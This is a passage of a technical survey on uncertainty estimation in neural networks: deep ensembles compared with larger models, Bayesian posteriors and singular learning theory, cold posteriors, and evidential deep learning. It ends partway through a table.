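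Methods that approximate the posterior around one pretrained model, such as the Laplace approximation that Rosso and colleagues applied to Phi-2, have the same limitation as adapter ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses adapters on one 7-billion-parameter model as an approximate posterior to compare the difficulty of three question datasets. That comparison may still be informative because the pretrained model is the same for all three. The absolute uncertainty values leave out the differences that another pretraining run would have produced and the error due to limited capacity.

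One can also try to restore diversity by rewarding models for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained branched copies with such a reward at four model sizes. The reward made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the increase in spread, so the pooled prediction hardly improved. With arithmetic pooling, the prediction got worse at every size. The table gives the results for a 2.8-million-parameter model, in bits per byte and with geometric pooling.

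| Pair | Members' average loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late branching | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
| Late branching with a reward for disagreement | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Independent training | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

Rewarding disagreement raised the share of error the ensemble could detect, but mostly by adding new errors to its members. The amount of error it couldn't detect barely changed. Wood and colleagues had warned against maximising diversity because more disagreement helps only if the members don't get correspondingly worse. The independently trained models disagreed more than the rewarded pair without any increase in their average loss.

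## Whether an ensemble still beats one larger model

Training an ensemble of M networks from separate seeds takes about M times as much computation as training one, and that computation could instead train a single larger network. Several studies suggest that the larger network does everything the ensemble does, while others find conditions in which the ensemble performs better. The result depends largely on whether researchers hold accuracy, parameters, training computation or data equal.

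### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the claim that disagreement gives deep ensembles better uncertainty estimates and more robustness on out-of-distribution images. They trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each. The out-of-distribution images showed the same classes as the training images but came from newly collected test sets or other sources, or were digitally corrupted.

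They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U(p) = 1 − Σ p(k)², which splits in the same way as entropy:

U(p̄) = average U(pₘ) + variance of the members' probabilities

If two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty is 0.5, with 0.18 coming from the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 from the variance between their predictions.

The ensembles' variance was higher on out-of-distribution images, as earlier studies had reported. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, the difference shrank to at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The ensembles disagreed more on shifted images because each member was less confident on them, which can also be measured with a single network. Exact Bayesian inference did give extra variance on out-of-distribution inputs after a similar adjustment,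 so the ensemble members did not behave like samples from a true posterior.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. Measuring both improvements from the same baseline raises the correlation by itself, so a comparison with controls is more informative. The improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

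The results for robustness were similar. A single network's accuracy on the original test set largely predicts its accuracy on a shifted one, and ensembles followed the same trend. The coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. The same was true of ensembles that mixed architectures.

These results don't show that the larger network is the better choice. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) describe it as four times as wide as one ResNet-18. Because the number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, the larger network would have about 16 times the parameters of one ResNet-18, or four times the ensemble's total. Abe and colleagues themselves call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and note that a single network of equal quality can be hard to train.

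### The cost of extra diversity

Ordinary ensembles may not be diverse enough to show an advantage. To test this, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on four image datasets. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions, and tried four ways of measuring those differences. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of ordinary ensembles.

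| | Small networks, such as ResNet-8 | Large networks, such as ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity rewarded | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Diversity penalised | Worse in 56% of 82, better in 4% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s had an accuracy of 71.5%. A strong reward for diversity lowered accuracy to 70.2%, while a mild penalty on diversity left it almost unchanged at 71.4%.

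Abe and colleagues argue that rewarding diversity hurts large classifiers because they are already confident and correct on most images. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, for a pooled loss of 0.010 nats. If the reward pushes one member down to 0.60, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.114. The other members can't make up the difference because their probabilities can't exceed 1. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, so even large networks could benefit from the reward. In classification, most of the images on which the reward increased disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly.

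Mixing architectures adds diversity without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles of four from 304 trained networks. Ensembles with mixed architectures performed slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good. Choosing better members helped far more, even though better networks disagreed less. By contrast, the most diverse ensembles of decision trees performed best.

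### Ensembles of random-feature regressors

Dern and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason why large networks gain so little from ensembling. They studied random-feature regressors, simplified networks whose hidden units keep their random initial settings while training adjusts only the output weights:

f(x) = (1/√P) Σ θⱼ φ(ωⱼ, x)

Here φ(ωⱼ, x) is the output of hidden unit j, ωⱼ is its random setting and θⱼ is its trained weight. When P is larger than D, the model is overparameterised and can fit all D training targets exactly in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

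Their theorem concerns the average of infinitely many such models, each with the same finite P and its own random units. It states that at every input this average equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many units,

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y is the list of training targets. The matrix K holds the average product of a unit's outputs for each pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the same averages for x paired with each training input.

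The theorem assumes that the units are independent draws from one distribution and that their outputs rarely take extreme values. It also assumes that any D or more units can almost surely fit any set of targets, and that training doesn't penalize large weights. The common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, violates the fitting condition, but arbitrarily close approximations to it do not. Earlier proofs required Gaussian features.

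These assumptions seem too weak to guarantee exact equality. In one small case, the only training input has a target of 1, and each random unit is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A outputs 1 at the training input and 0 at a test input, and type B outputs 2 at both. A model with two A units predicts 0 at the test input, one with two B units predicts 1, and one with a unit of each type predicts 0.8. The average over random two-unit models is 0.65, but the infinitely wide model predicts 0.8. The gap shrinks to about 0.001 with 200 units per model. It is therefore safer to read the theorem as a close approximation for wide ensemble members that is exact under stronger assumptions, such as Gaussian features. In an experiment by Dern and colleagues with six training points, the average of 10,000 models looked identical to the infinitely wide one.

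The equivalence fails for small models, where P is less than D. No member can fit every training target, so their average generally doesn't either. Averaging over different random units acts like a penalty on large weights, and its strength depends on P. On California house price data, large ensembles differed substantially from a very wide model when P was below D, and much less when P was above D. Neural networks showed the same pattern less sharply.

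Averaging M independent models divides the variance of the prediction by M. Giving one model M times as many units also divides it by about M, so the two options should have similar errors. Experiments with random-feature models and small perceptrons were consistent with this.

The result also changes what ensemble variance means. If the members' average is the infinitely wide model, their variance is the expected squared difference between one member and that model. It measures how far the prediction would move if the network had more units. With Gaussian features, the variance is

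r²(x) · ‖f∞‖² / (P − D − 1),

where ‖f∞‖² is the same for every input. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance from Gaussian process regression, a standard Bayesian method, so the ensemble ranks inputs as that method would. But the size of the variance depends on P. With six training points, going from 200 to 400 units roughly halves it, although no new data have arrived. With ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the variance also followed a substantially different pattern across inputs from the Bayesian one.

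They conclude that ensemble variance is not a conventional measure of uncertainty. That is a little strong if epistemic uncertainty includes whatever a better model could remove, since some of the variance would then count. But the variance leaves out the error of the infinitely wide model, which is still trained on only D examples.

### When should two language models beat one?

Random-feature models don't learn their internal features, so the theorem can't settle the question for language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues approach it through measured scaling laws. An ensemble wins when its spread, the loss that pooling removes, is greater than the loss a larger model would save. They assume that

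- one model's loss is E + A/P^α + B/D^α, with the same exponent for size and data;
- the spread of M members is (1 − 1/M) · c/P^γ, with γ smaller than α.

To match parameters, compare M models of size P with one model of size M·P trained on the same D tokens. The larger model saves (A/P^α)(1 − M^(−α)), so the ensemble wins when

P^(α−γ) > A(1 − M^(−α)) / [c(1 − 1/M)].

The left side grows with P, so the ensemble eventually wins if both laws continue to hold.

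If the comparison matches only training computation, which is proportional to P × D, the larger model gets √M times the parameters and √M times the data. If every model divides its computation optimally between parameters and data, the size and data terms are equal, and the larger model lowers the loss by 2(A/P^α)(1 − M^(−α/2)). This reduction is greater, so the ensemble needs larger members to beat the single model.

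The Pythia models provide a worked example with matched parameters. The published spread constants are c = 0.0270 and γ = 0.138, with P in billions and loss in nats per byte. Fitting the average losses of the five ensemble sizes, with a floor of 0.334, gives A ≈ 0.208 and α ≈ 0.247. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a lower α of 0.191 when they fitted ten Pythia sizes with a lower floor.

| Parameters per member | Loss saved by pooling two models | Loss saved by doubling one model |
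|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0135 | 0.0327 |
| 100 billion | 0.0072 | 0.0105 |
| 3.3 trillion | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 10 trillion | 0.0038 | 0.0034 |

The crossover comes at about 3.3 trillion parameters per member, about 8,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit. It is very sensitive to the constants, because solving for P raises the ratio of the two savings to the power 1/(α − γ), here about 9. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that the crossover rises from 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters as the assumed floor falls from 0.334 to 0.260. For DataDecide models trained on C4 and matched on computation, their range is 20 billion to 750 billion. The budgets for those models were not split optimally, so comparing the two ranges doesn't test the predicted order of the crossovers.

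Most of the ensembles they measured still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. Among their character-level models, for example, three networks of 21 million parameters had a pooled loss of 0.839 nats per byte. A single network of 51 million parameters, fewer than the three have in total, would have reached about 0.813 on the same amount of text.

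Whether an ensemble beats a single model can depend on which budget is held equal. A pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.5594, lower than the 0.5650 of a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of data. But a model with 598 million parameters and about a quarter more data, which used nearly the same training compute as the pair, also reached 0.5594. Even the pair's advantage over the larger model is uncertain, because the models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

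Ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the spread among their members is higher. Many of these ensembles beat single models with the same budget.

### When data run out

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) make the best case for ensembles in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text, so they asked how to train a language model when data are fixed but computation is not. They trained repeatedly on the same text and used regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting). As computation grew, ensembles of independently trained models approached a significantly lower loss than the regularised recipe without ensembling.

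The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match the loss of the best combination of methods at 200 million tokens. That figure is a projected limit, and it includes the gains from repetition, regularisation and larger models as well as from ensembling. 200 million tokens is a tiny training set for a language model, but Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that the improvement persists with more data.

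The conflict with the other studies is smaller than it looks. In the loss law above, enlarging a single model removes only the term A/P^α, so B/D^α remains when D is fixed. Models with different seeds can make different errors on the same limited data, and pooling removes some of those errors. The two laws imply that, with D fixed, an ensemble of large enough members would have a lower loss than a single model of any size. With the Pythia constants, the members would have to be impossibly large, so the laws agree with the direction of Kim and colleagues' result but don't explain its size.

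Repeated passes over the data may account for some of the rest, since Vyas and colleagues found that they can enlarge the differences between seeds. These models are also regularised too strongly for the theorem to guarantee much. Dern and colleagues proved that a penalty on large weights separates the ensemble from the infinitely wide model by at most an amount proportional to the penalty, so a strong penalty allows a large difference. A larger model is thus usually the better use of a budget when fresh data are plentiful, and an ensemble becomes more attractive as they run out.

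### Predicting better and knowing when one is wrong

Distillation trains a single student model to imitate an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained a student that was eight times smaller and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in predictions. But the student outputs only one distribution for each input, so anyone who wants to measure disagreement has to keep the ensemble.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members predicted error better than one member's predictive entropy in the larger public language models. They did not compare it with the entropy of a larger model that cost as much as the ensemble, so their test doesn't show that an ensemble predicts error better for the same money. The image results of Abe and colleagues suggest that it might not, though they tested only familiar classes.

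The language-model test treated a stronger model's predictions as the truth, so a measure scores well on it by predicting where a more capable model's predictions would differ. Abe and colleagues and Dern and colleagues say ensemble variance measures something close to this. Such a measure is useful, but it can miss errors that the stronger model would also make.

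## Why a Bayesian posterior over network weights does not shrink to a point

A Bayesian posterior covers every setting of the weights that the prior and the data leave plausible, while a deep ensemble contains only the solutions its training procedure reaches. In simple statistical models, the posterior narrows to a single point as the amount of data D grows, but in a neural network much of it stays wide however large D becomes. This is true even where the posterior's predictions have become precise, and those predictions can still be wrong.

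### The classical 1/D law

Suppose y = θx plus Gaussian noise with known variance σ², and the prior for θ is a Gaussian with variance s². Each example adds x²/σ² to the precision of θ, which is the inverse of its variance. If m is the average of x², then after D examples

posterior variance of θ = 1 / (1/s² + Dm/σ²).

The prior's term does not grow with D, so for large D the variance is about σ²/(Dm). If σ², s² and m are all 1, the variance is 0.01 after 99 examples and 0.001 after 999. The uncertainty about the average y at an input x is x² times this variance, so it falls at the same rate.

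The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this result to many other models. It states that as D grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the parameters that make the data most probable, with covariance I⁻¹/D. Here I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect the predicted probabilities. The factor 1/D appears because the log posterior has one term per example, so its curvature at the peak grows in proportion to D, and a Gaussian's variance is the inverse of that curvature. A standard version of the theorem assumes, in outline, that:

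- the examples are independent, and one setting θ₀ of the parameters describes exactly how they arise;
- no other setting gives the same predictions;
- the log probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and the Fisher information matrix at θ₀ is invertible, so any small step away from θ₀ changes the predictions to first order;
- the prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀;
- the number of parameters P stays fixed as D grows.

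A network can easily meet the condition on the prior. But many settings of its weights give the same predictions, its Fisher information matrix is usually not invertible, and the functions it can represent rarely include the true one. In practice, researchers also increase the number of parameters, P, along with the amount of data, D.

### Two weights with one product

The smallest model that behaves like a network in this respect is y = abx plus noise, a chain of two linear units. The data depend on the weights only through the product ab. The classical law applies to that product, so its posterior variance falls as σ²/(Dm).

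The separate weights, however, remain uncertain. If the true product is 1, all pairs on the curve ab = 1, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1), make the same predictions, so even unlimited data cannot rule any of them out. Only the prior distinguishes between them. If a and b each have a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the posterior standard deviation of a approaches 1.20 as D grows. This is larger than the prior's standard deviation of 1 because a product of 1 makes values of a near zero very unlikely. Even if we count only positive values of a, the standard deviation approaches 0.48.

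The Fisher information matrix shows the problem directly. The slope of the prediction with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so the matrix is

(m/σ²) · [b², ab; ab, a²],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so it has no inverse. A small step that increases a and decreases b in the right ratio leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Symmetries and untested directions

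Each ReLU unit in a real network also has a curve of equivalent weights, like the curve ab = 1. Doubling the unit's input doubles its output, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

Reordering the hidden units gives separate copies of a solution instead of a continuous curve. A layer of ten units has 10! orderings, about 3.6 million. With enough data, the posterior around each copy could narrow to a point, but the posterior as a whole would still be spread over all the copies. Rosso and colleagues think disagreement under dropout stayed roughly flat as their ResNets grew because the extra parameters mostly added new ways to represent the same functions.

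The posterior stays wide in other directions because they don't affect the training predictions. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on any training prediction, so their posterior equals the prior for any D. If one of these weights feeds directly into a raw score and has a prior variance of 1, it adds 1 to the variance of that score for a new image whose corner pixel is 1.

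Training data can leave many directions in weight space untested. At any one setting of the weights, small changes can move the predicted probabilities for D images in ten classes in at most 9D independent ways. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the limit is 450,000. A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, so at least 96% of the directions in its weight space leave every training prediction unchanged to first order.

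Posterior width that comes from a symmetry of the network never affects its predictions. Width in directions that the training data don't constrain doesn't hurt the fit to those data, but it can greatly affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The total width of the posterior over the weights doesn't distinguish between these two kinds.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models whose Fisher information matrix has no inverse. Sumio Watanabe set it out in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly good solutions become rare as one demands a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

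V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

In a classical model, the loss rises quadratically in all P directions. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a region about √ε wide in each direction, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(P/2) and λ = P/2. In the two-weight model with a true product of 1, the low-loss weights form a strip around the curve where the two weights multiply to 1. Only the strip's width shrinks, in proportion to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

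| Model | Best solution | Half the parameter count | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax + bz, with separate inputs x and z | any a and b | 1 | 1 |
| y = abx | ab = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| y = a²x | a = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ten linear layers, each a 100 × 100 matrix | any invertible product | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The third model has only one best weight, so its posterior does shrink to a point. But near zero the loss rises as a⁴, so the posterior variance of a falls only as 1/√D. Halving the variance takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much under the classical law.

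As Rosso and colleagues summarise the theory, the expected excess loss is λ/D plus terms that become negligible as D grows. This is the classical 1/D rate with λ in place of P/2. With a million independent examples, the ten-layer linear model would have an excess loss of about 0.005 nats, instead of the 0.05 that its 100,000 parameters suggest.

The law does not yet describe large language models. With a prior that is positive at the best solution, λ can't exceed P/2. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, λ/D would be at most 0.025 nats per token. In the scaling-law fits, limited data accounts for 0.075 to 0.142 nats, at least three times that bound. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns a fixed model averaged over its whole posterior as D becomes very large, whereas Chinchilla is a single network trained on only 20 tokens per parameter.

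Estimating λ for a real network takes some ingenuity because no one can measure V(ε) directly. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gave a method that works even when the true distribution is unknown. It samples weights from a softened posterior in which each example counts only 1/log D as much as usual, and compares their average training loss with the loss at the best weights:

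λ ≈ (D / log D) · (average loss − lowest loss)

A small rise in loss means many of the samples are nearly equivalent solutions, so λ is low. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts this method to a single trained network by keeping the samples near its weights.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested a method that estimates the local learning coefficient, λ, from small batches of data. The estimates were accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where λ is known from theory. On small ReLU networks, the method gave nearly the same results as an older one that uses all the data at every step. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known value of λ, which isn't available for large nonlinear networks.

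*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the theory to compression. If a network's weights can change a lot without raising its loss, they can be stored at lower precision. The study rounded, factorised and pruned the weights of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It excluded checkpoints after training step 90,000 because the original runs appeared unstable from then on.

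### Certain of the best wrong model

The λ/D law describes progress toward the best solution the network can represent, which may still be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart studied this case, called misspecification, in 2012. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues summarise the result, the posterior can concentrate around the predictor closest to the truth in KL divergence, with variance falling as 1/D, even when the truth lies outside the model. The theorem needs regularity conditions that networks violate.

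Suppose y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a statistician fits the straight line y = θx. The best slope is 0.75, and after 30,000 examples its posterior standard deviation is 0.001. At x = 1 the line predicts 0.75 when the true average is 1, an error of 250 posterior standard deviations. With a hundred times as much data, the same error would be 2,500 posterior standard deviations, because the posterior would be ten times narrower.

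The posterior also understates how much the fitted slope varies between data sets. In this example, the slope's actual standard deviation is about 1.6 times the posterior's, because the curve's departures from the line act as extra noise that the model doesn't account for.

With enough data, the posterior of a fixed-size network concentrates on the weights that give the best predictions the network can make. Many different weights can give those same predictions, lying along curves or in equivalent copies, so the posterior can stay spread over weights even as the predictions become certain. Those predictions still include any error caused by the network's limited size.

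### Sampling a real posterior

These arguments concern exact posteriors, whereas most practical methods use rough approximations. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came much closer with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This form of Markov chain Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over the posterior surface:

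1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, computing the slope from the full training set each time.
3. Accept or reject the final position so as to correct for the errors that the finite steps introduce.

Each posterior sample for a 20-layer ResNet on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images took 70,248 steps. The whole run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

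For most weights, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's. This fits the two-weight model, in which the data determine a combination of the weights precisely but leave each weight about as uncertain as before.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three independent chains and compared the variation within each chain to the variation across all three. The two were nearly equal for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images. Some individual weights, however, varied much less within a chain than across all three, so the chains covered different parts of weight space while producing a similar range of predictions. We would expect this if many regions of weight space contain similar functions, though no one can prove that the chains found every important region.

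The predictions had not narrowed to a point either. For some test images, the probability given to the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0 across samples from one chain. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights favours very confident networks, and that the data don't remove this preference. The averaged predictions of many overconfident networks can still be well calibrated.

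They also used HMC to judge methods that need less compute. The table shows how often each method's top class matched HMC's on CIFAR-10, and the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, compared with the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
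| Best stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo method | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference with independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, was closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) than variational inference was. Both methods were more confident than HMC, so they underestimate the sampled posterior's predictive entropy. On corrupted images, HMC was less accurate than the ensemble, so a closer approximation to the posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions.

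### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had found that the posterior seemed too wide. They sampled weights from

p_T(w) ∝ [p(data | w) · p(w)]^(1/T),

where w stands for the weights and T for the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures sharpen it. At T = 0.1, each example counts ten times, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 images count as 500,000. In the linear regression above, this would cut the posterior variance to a tenth.

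On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 posterior sampled at temperature T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinarily trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even T = 0.0001 beat the single network. A small text classifier trained on film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the model and prior were right, temperatures below 1 should make predictions worse on average, because they overcount the data.

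Wenzel and colleagues looked for errors in their sampling and found none large enough to explain the effect. They then suspected the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 for every weight. A ResNet with weights drawn at random from this prior assigned almost all images to the same few classes. But changing the variance didn't remove the effect. In perceptrons, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider, so the ordinary posterior became a worse basis for prediction as P grew.

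Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped and shifted copies of training images. The effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. The copies supply extra information that the usual formula leaves out, so some sharpening of the posterior is reasonable.

Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used none. Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss on the same task. But they used a much smaller prior variance, 1/40 or 1/50 (the paper gives both) instead of 1. The different sampler may matter too, since Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs against HMC only on very small networks.

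Later work points to several causes of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of curation, data augmentation and the prior alone. Curation matters because dataset makers often discard images with disputed labels, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites earlier research finding that data-informed priors seem to weaken the effect in small models, while in larger ones it grows. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, where the posterior gives too much weight to functions that fit the data poorly.

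These explanations are compatible, since a bad prior and undercounted evidence can each cause underfitting. They also limit how well posterior width measures missing knowledge, because the width depends on how much evidence each example is assumed to provide, and for image classifiers that assumption can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Do cheap approximations track the posterior as networks grow?

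No one can run HMC on a large language model. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, propose an estimate that needs only one trained network. Let g be the gradient of a predicted probability, a list of how much it changes with each weight, and C the posterior covariance of the weights. For small changes,

variance of the prediction ≈ gᵀ C g.

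The paper replaces C with a constant times the identity matrix, as if every weight were equally uncertain and independent of the others. The estimate is then proportional to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. Part of the paper's justification is that the data determine a large network's weights in only a small subspace. In all other directions, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior, which is equally wide in every direction.

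This argument has a weakness, because the gradient for a familiar input points along directions that the data constrain. In the model y = abx, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax). Its squared length is 2x² at (1, 1) and 4.25x² at (2, 0.5), which gives the same predictions. The true variance of the prediction goes to zero as D grows. The squared length still ranks inputs correctly, since both quantities are proportional to x², but it does not show how large the variance is.

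Grünefeld and colleagues compared the estimate with HMC on a toy problem of classifying points in concentric rings, and with variational inference on clusters of points. They measured agreement by rank correlation and by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two measures, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

| Parameters | HMC: Pearson | HMC: rank | Variational: Pearson | Variational: rank |
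|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.97 | – | – |
| 1,284 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 17,412 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 266,244 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1.07 million | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 67 million | – | – | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Agreement with HMC fell at intermediate sizes and then recovered unevenly. Grünefeld and colleagues say the recovery starts roughly where P exceeds D. Against variational inference, Pearson's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.70 over the largest sizes, although they call the trend "monotonically improving". Agreement with variational inference is also a weaker test, because this form of it treats the weights as independent, as the gradient estimate does.

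The results support using the uncertainty estimate to rank inputs within one network, at least on small problems. But for four large language models, it scored only 0.52 at predicting which answers to factual questions were correct, where 0.5 is chance. The estimate also can't be used to tell whether a larger model's posterior is narrower, because each model has its own unknown constant. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a predictor of correct answers on the estimates from three of the models, it did no better than chance on the fourth.

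## Networks trained to report their own epistemic uncertainty

Ensembles and posterior samples need many sets of weights. The gradient estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues needs only one set, but it assumes that every weight is equally uncertain. Evidential deep learning also uses one network, and trains it to output its epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction. However, the usual training losses don't reward the network for reporting the right amount of uncertainty. Training on several independent labels for the same input does reward this, but requires collecting those labels.

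### A distribution over probabilities

An evidential network is a second-order predictor, meaning it outputs a distribution over probability distributions. With two classes, it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution over p, the probability of class A. The density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean, m = a/(a + b), is the prediction, and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1).

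For a given mean, the sum a + b sets the width. Researchers read this sum as a count of evidence, because a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees h heads and t tails ends up with a = h + 1 and b = t + 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, and Beta(51, 51) is the posterior after 50 heads and 50 tails. With more than two classes, the network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution. The entropy formulas for disagreement still apply, with draws from this distribution in place of ensemble members.

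### What the log loss rewards

Suppose a fraction q of the labels for some input are A. Many evidential methods compute the log loss for every value of p and average it over the network's distribution Q:

average loss = ∫ Q(p) [−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)] dp

The bracket is smallest at p = q, so the loss is lowest when Q puts all its probability on that value. With q = 0.5, the average loss is 1 nat for Beta(1, 1), 0.746 for Beta(5, 5) and 0.698 for Beta(50, 50). Putting all the probability at 0.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.693. The calculation doesn't use D. After ten tosses with five heads, a network gets the lowest loss by reporting complete certainty that the coin is fair.

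Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) require that, under a second-order loss, reported uncertainty fall on average as D grows and the reported distribution converge to the true probability. The loss above fails the first requirement because reported uncertainty is zero from the start. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to regression and count data, assuming a convex loss and a network flexible enough to represent any function.

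Other methods average p before taking the log loss. The loss then depends only on the mean, so Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give a loss of 0.693 for a fair coin. The width is unidentifiable, meaning no amount of data can determine it.

The same problem affects the evidential method for regression that Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its network outputs a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about both the mean and the noise variance of a Gaussian. The distribution's parameters are a centre, a count ν of observations supporting the centre, and two noise parameters, α and β. If α = 2, the expected noise variance is β and the epistemic variance of the mean is β/ν, but the predicted distribution of the target depends only on the sum of these two variances. A noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1 therefore fit any data set exactly as well as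 1.8 and 0.2.

### A width set by the regularizer

To prevent these failures, most methods add a regularizer, a penalty for moving away from a broad prior. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight r, the loss for one input becomes

average loss + r · KL(Q‖uniform).

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the exact optimum. For two classes, collecting the terms under one logarithm shows that the loss equals r · KL(Q‖Q*) plus a constant, where

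Q*(p) ∝ p^(q/r) (1 − p)^((1−q)/r).

This is a Beta distribution with a = 1 + q/r and b = 1 + (1 − q)/r. It is the posterior after 1/r tosses, regardless of how many tosses the training data contain. The table compares its standard deviation with that of a real posterior when half the tosses are heads.

| | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 1,000,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
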